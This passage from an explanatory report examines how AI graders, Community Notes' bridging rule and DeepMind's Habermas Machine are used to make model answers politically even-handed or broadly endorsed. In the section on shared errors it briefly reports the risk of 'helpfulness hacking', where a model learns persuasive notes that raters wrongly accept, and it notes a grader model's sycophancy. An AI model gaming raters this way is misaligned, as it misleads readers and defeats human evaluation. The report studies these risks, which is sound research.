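A grader is a language model with its own training, so it may not detect a slant it shares with the model it grades. Gemma's preference for sycophancy shows that a grader's judgments can depart from the standard it is applying.

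Favouritism towards a grader's own brand seems to be a small problem. Claude gave Gemini and Grok higher marks for even-handedness than it gave itself. Phan and colleagues repeated their main test with four graders from different companies, and the trained Qwen model came first with all of them. Its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek as the grader to 61.5% with GPT-5.5. Among the commercial models in that comparison, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each ranked themselves first, but Claude ranked itself last.

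Agreement among graders is weaker evidence against biases they share. If all four learned from similar text that a certain phrase is neutral, they will all pass it. The reference answers in Political Consistency Training raise a similar problem, because the training treats their midpoint as balanced. Phan and colleagues had a language model check that the left and right versions differed enough, and 97.6% of Gemini's pairs passed, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But a pair can pass this check even if its midpoint is left or right of centre. The researchers accept that the trained model would inherit such a lean, and they haven't tested references written by people.

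### When balance misstates the facts

The midpoint between two political positions can be false. If the left-leaning reference answer on global warming stresses that humans cause it, and the right-leaning one stresses doubts about that, an answer halfway between them would overstate the doubt. This is false balance, which means presenting a well-established view and a fringe view as equally credible.

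All three developers of these tests know about the problem. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of 38 techniques, and they dropped scientific topics that have no policy dimension. They say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, but they haven't shown this, because their reward peaks at the midpoint and neither of their two scores measures whether an answer is true.

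Timoneda's audit found that five of the six commercial systems kept the same position for every user on climate change and on the moral status of Nazism, even under pressure. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. A model can evidently show restraint on abortion without being vague about settled matters.

A developer could also check answers for factual accuracy first and reward balance only among those that pass, much as G3PO ranks correctness ahead of preference. Someone would still have to decide which claims are settled. It is easy to decide that for a claim about what year the assault weapons ban ended, but much harder for a claim about whether the ban saved lives.

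### Whether the answers seem fairer to people

Phan and colleagues say their method has the advantage of needing no human labels for political content. This also means no Democrat or Republican has judged whether the trained model's answers are fairer than the old ones. Gaebler and colleagues likewise had a language model predict whether liberal or conservative Americans would view an answer more favourably. OpenAI consulted people about its standard but published no ratings from them of the answers.

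This gap matters because graders may penalize wording that readers see as fair. In the survey of 24 models, Americans saw less slant in answers that used words such as "complex" and "balance". Phan and colleagues list phrases like "It's a complex and sensitive issue" as a way of evading the question, and their training discourages such hedging. A model trained this way could become more consistent and still strike readers as more biased.

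Asking readers about single answers wouldn't show whether the model is even-handed either. Someone who asks for a critique of Islam doesn't see what the model would have written about Christianity, so they can't compare the two for bias. Readers would have to see both answers side by side, as the grader does.

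## Rewarding answers that opposing groups both accept

A developer who doesn't want to leave political judgements to an AI grader can keep human ratings and combine them so that an answer scores well when people who usually disagree like it. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses this kind of rule. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X then shows the public only the notes that raters with opposing viewpoints find helpful.

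### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule under the feature's original name. A model tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates the viewpoints from the ratings alone. Raters who tend to like the same notes get viewpoints with the same sign, and raters who tend to disagree get opposite signs. In practice, the viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right. If a note is popular with only one side, the last term accounts for most of its popularity. The note's score measures the remaining support and must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear in public.

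Suppose 100 people rate two answers about the assault weapons ban. Eighty support gun control (viewpoint +1) and 20 oppose it (viewpoint −1). The average rating plus the rater's leniency is 0.20 for everyone.

| | One-sided answer for the ban | Answer with both sides' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who find it helpful | 95% | 70% |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 78% | 70% |
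| Answer's viewpoint | +0.425 | 0 |
| Answer's score | 0.325 | 0.50 |

A simple count of votes favours the one-sided answer, but the Community Notes rule favours the balanced answer, the only one to score at least 0.40.

An evenly mixed panel would make the same choice, by 70% to 52.5%. The rule's advantage is that X doesn't have to recruit such a panel or ask anyone about their politics. But in this example the score is the average of the two camps' ratings minus 0.20, so high ratings from one camp can offset low ratings from the other. An answer that all the supporters and half the opponents found helpful would score 0.55, higher than the balanced answer.

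The real model also penalises large values, and it penalises a note's score five times as heavily as its viewpoint. So when either could explain the votes, the model attributes most of the support to viewpoint. If only supporters of gun control had rated the one-sided answer, at most a sixth of its support above 0.20 would count towards its score, which would be at most 0.125. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) points out that an extra "helpful" vote from a note's own side can even lower its score.

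The penalty also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to be published, as if each note started with about nine ratings that gave it no support. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 10 ratings must average 0.76 above what leniency and viewpoint predict, while a note with 100 ratings needs 0.44. X publishes about 9% of notes. This caution makes sense if a bad public correction does more harm than a missing one.

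Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to compare the rule with an earlier one that required 84% of ratings to be helpful. Notes chosen by the earlier rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new rule. Republicans found the new rule's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the baseline, and Democrats about 3 points.

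The 41% may overstate the new rule's effect, because the researchers used that survey to choose among several candidate rules. In a later survey, the effect was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

### Training note writers on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using these ratings to train models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note, and the scoring rule would combine the predicted ratings into an expected note score, which would be the reward in training. With the ratings in the table, a model would learn to write the balanced answer. Human raters would still decide which notes the public sees.

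The proposal contains no experiment, but X has since opened note writing to AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Eighteen percent of their notes reached helpful status, more than double the rate for human-written notes. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

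The largest contributor is X's own Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that reached helpful status. One of its two models, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. The other, Grok 4.20, gets more detailed instructions instead.

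Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for the two models, so the figures don't show what the extra training achieved. The Community Writer also chooses posts that are likely to get a helpful note, filters its drafts, and deletes notes whose early ratings look poor. X should have the data for a better comparison, because it let Grok 4.20 submit a second note alongside CN Grok's on a random 10% of posts. The two models had different instructions, though, which could explain some of the difference in their results.

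A model may not need this training to appeal to both sides. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a note writer from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini using only instructions, web research and automatic checks. It wrote 1,614 notes over three months, which they compared with human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters rated its notes 0.098 higher than the human notes and left-leaning raters rated them 0.095 higher, but right-leaning raters rated them only 0.012 higher.

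Raters could also attach tags to explain their ratings. When they had reservations about a note, they tagged 15% of the AI notes as argumentative or biased, compared with 22% of the human ones. They tagged the two kinds as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). They called the AI notes unnecessary more often, in many cases because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-5-mini as an assistant, so this result doesn't show what a base model would do. It is still a baseline that community feedback training should beat. A fair test would compare notes from the same model with and without that training, using the same instructions and raters.

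Raters can also explain what is wrong with a draft. Since February 2026, X has had Grok draft some notes and revise them in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions generally made notes more helpful. Grok adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context more often than subjective judgements. Even so, these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

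### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that people with different opinions can all endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on UK residents, mostly in groups of five.

Each person wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements for the group. A second model, the personalised reward model, used each person's paragraph to predict how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. DeepMind trained this model on earlier participants' rankings, much as OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model, but it scored each statement separately for each member of the group.

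The system used these scores to predict how each person would rank the candidates, then ran a simulated election. Under its voting method, a statement that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins. Unlike the Community Notes rule, this method picks a one-sided statement if three of five people rank it first, even if the other two rank it last and their first choice is a compromise that the three rank second.

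Participants then criticised the winning statement, which gave dissenters another chance to influence it, and the system wrote and selected a revised one. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The researchers estimated that the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first about two thirds of the time.

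To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups with a sixth member, chosen at random, as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators' statements, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

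Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical than the human mediators', and better at capturing the majority view. They also thought the machine's statements were less likely to represent the writer's own opinion.

However, these judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising. The article's summary nevertheless reports higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The item about the writer's own opinion gives some support to a claim of impartiality, but the machine had no clear advantage when the judges considered fairness directly.

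The judges compared the complete system with human mediators, not with a version that lacked preference training. Their ratings therefore can't show whether the training made the statements clearer or more impartial, or whether the underlying language model could already write that way.

There is better evidence that training increased agreement with the statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that removing parts of the system showed that the reward model and the election contributed most to endorsement. The small, trained reward model also outperformed a much larger general-purpose model given only instructions. They attribute this mainly to the reward model's training on people's preferences for this task. The reward model selected among finished statements, much like best-of-N selection, so this result doesn't show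 what would happen if developers used its scores to train the model that wrote them.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and endorsement was similarly high.

### What agreement across groups can miss

Like a politically mixed panel, the Community Notes rule can't correct a mistake that both camps make. If 70% of each camp liked an answer that wrongly said Congress repealed the assault weapons ban in 1998, that answer would score 0.50, the same as the accurate balanced answer. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, and its developers accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

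Training could make this worse. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that raters wrongly accept. Knowledgeable raters may not be able to prevent it. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence over a note's score once it has accounted for viewpoint. A rater who looked up when the ban ended would have no more influence than one who guessed.

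The method is still useful despite shared errors. Miller and colleagues cite an outside study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. Raters can check a note's sources, and there are many good sources on vaccines.

The rule can also penalise an accurate answer when only one camp rejects the facts. Suppose an answer says that humans are the main cause of global warming, and 95% of one camp and 20% of the other find it helpful. With the same 0.20 baseline, it scores 0.375 and falls below the threshold. A vague answer saying that climate is a complicated subject, which 65% of each camp finds helpful, scores 0.45 and passes.

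Li and colleagues expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to write in a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try new approaches. Tessler and colleagues similarly worry that if the Habermas Machine is used with large groups, a statement everyone can endorse may have little content. The published results don't show this blandness yet. The machine's statements were informative in small groups, and Li and Bakker's notes were longer than human ones and cited more sources. But the risk should be greatest when reinforcement learning trains a model to write text that maximises approval across camps, and neither experiment did this.

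A single left–right scale can also hide groups that don't fit on it. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because adding a second barely improved the accuracy of their predictions. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of each camp, and all its members find an answer insulting while 80% of everyone else finds it helpful. The minority's objections would count as noise in the model, and the answer, rated helpful by 72% of each camp, would score 0.52, slightly more than the balanced answer about the ban.

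The Habermas Machine predicts each person's preferences separately, so it doesn't depend on a single scale. But a majority can still outvote a minority in its election, and Tessler and colleagues caution that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. A developer could choose a voting method that gives minorities more weight, but that choice is also political.

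Some critics object to the goal itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Rewarding broad approval could also weaken an assistant's answer when someone asks for the strongest case against abortion, because that case needs arguments that many supporters of abortion rights will dislike.

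Using the method for an assistant would also require different data. Many people rate the same public note, but usually only the user rates an answer in a private chat. A developer would have to show the answer to people from opposing camps or train a reward model to predict their ratings. The method could reduce political flattery, because opponents of gun control have little reason to reward an answer that praises a user for supporting it. It would do less to reduce undeserved praise for a poem, because neither camp has a political reason to reject that praise.
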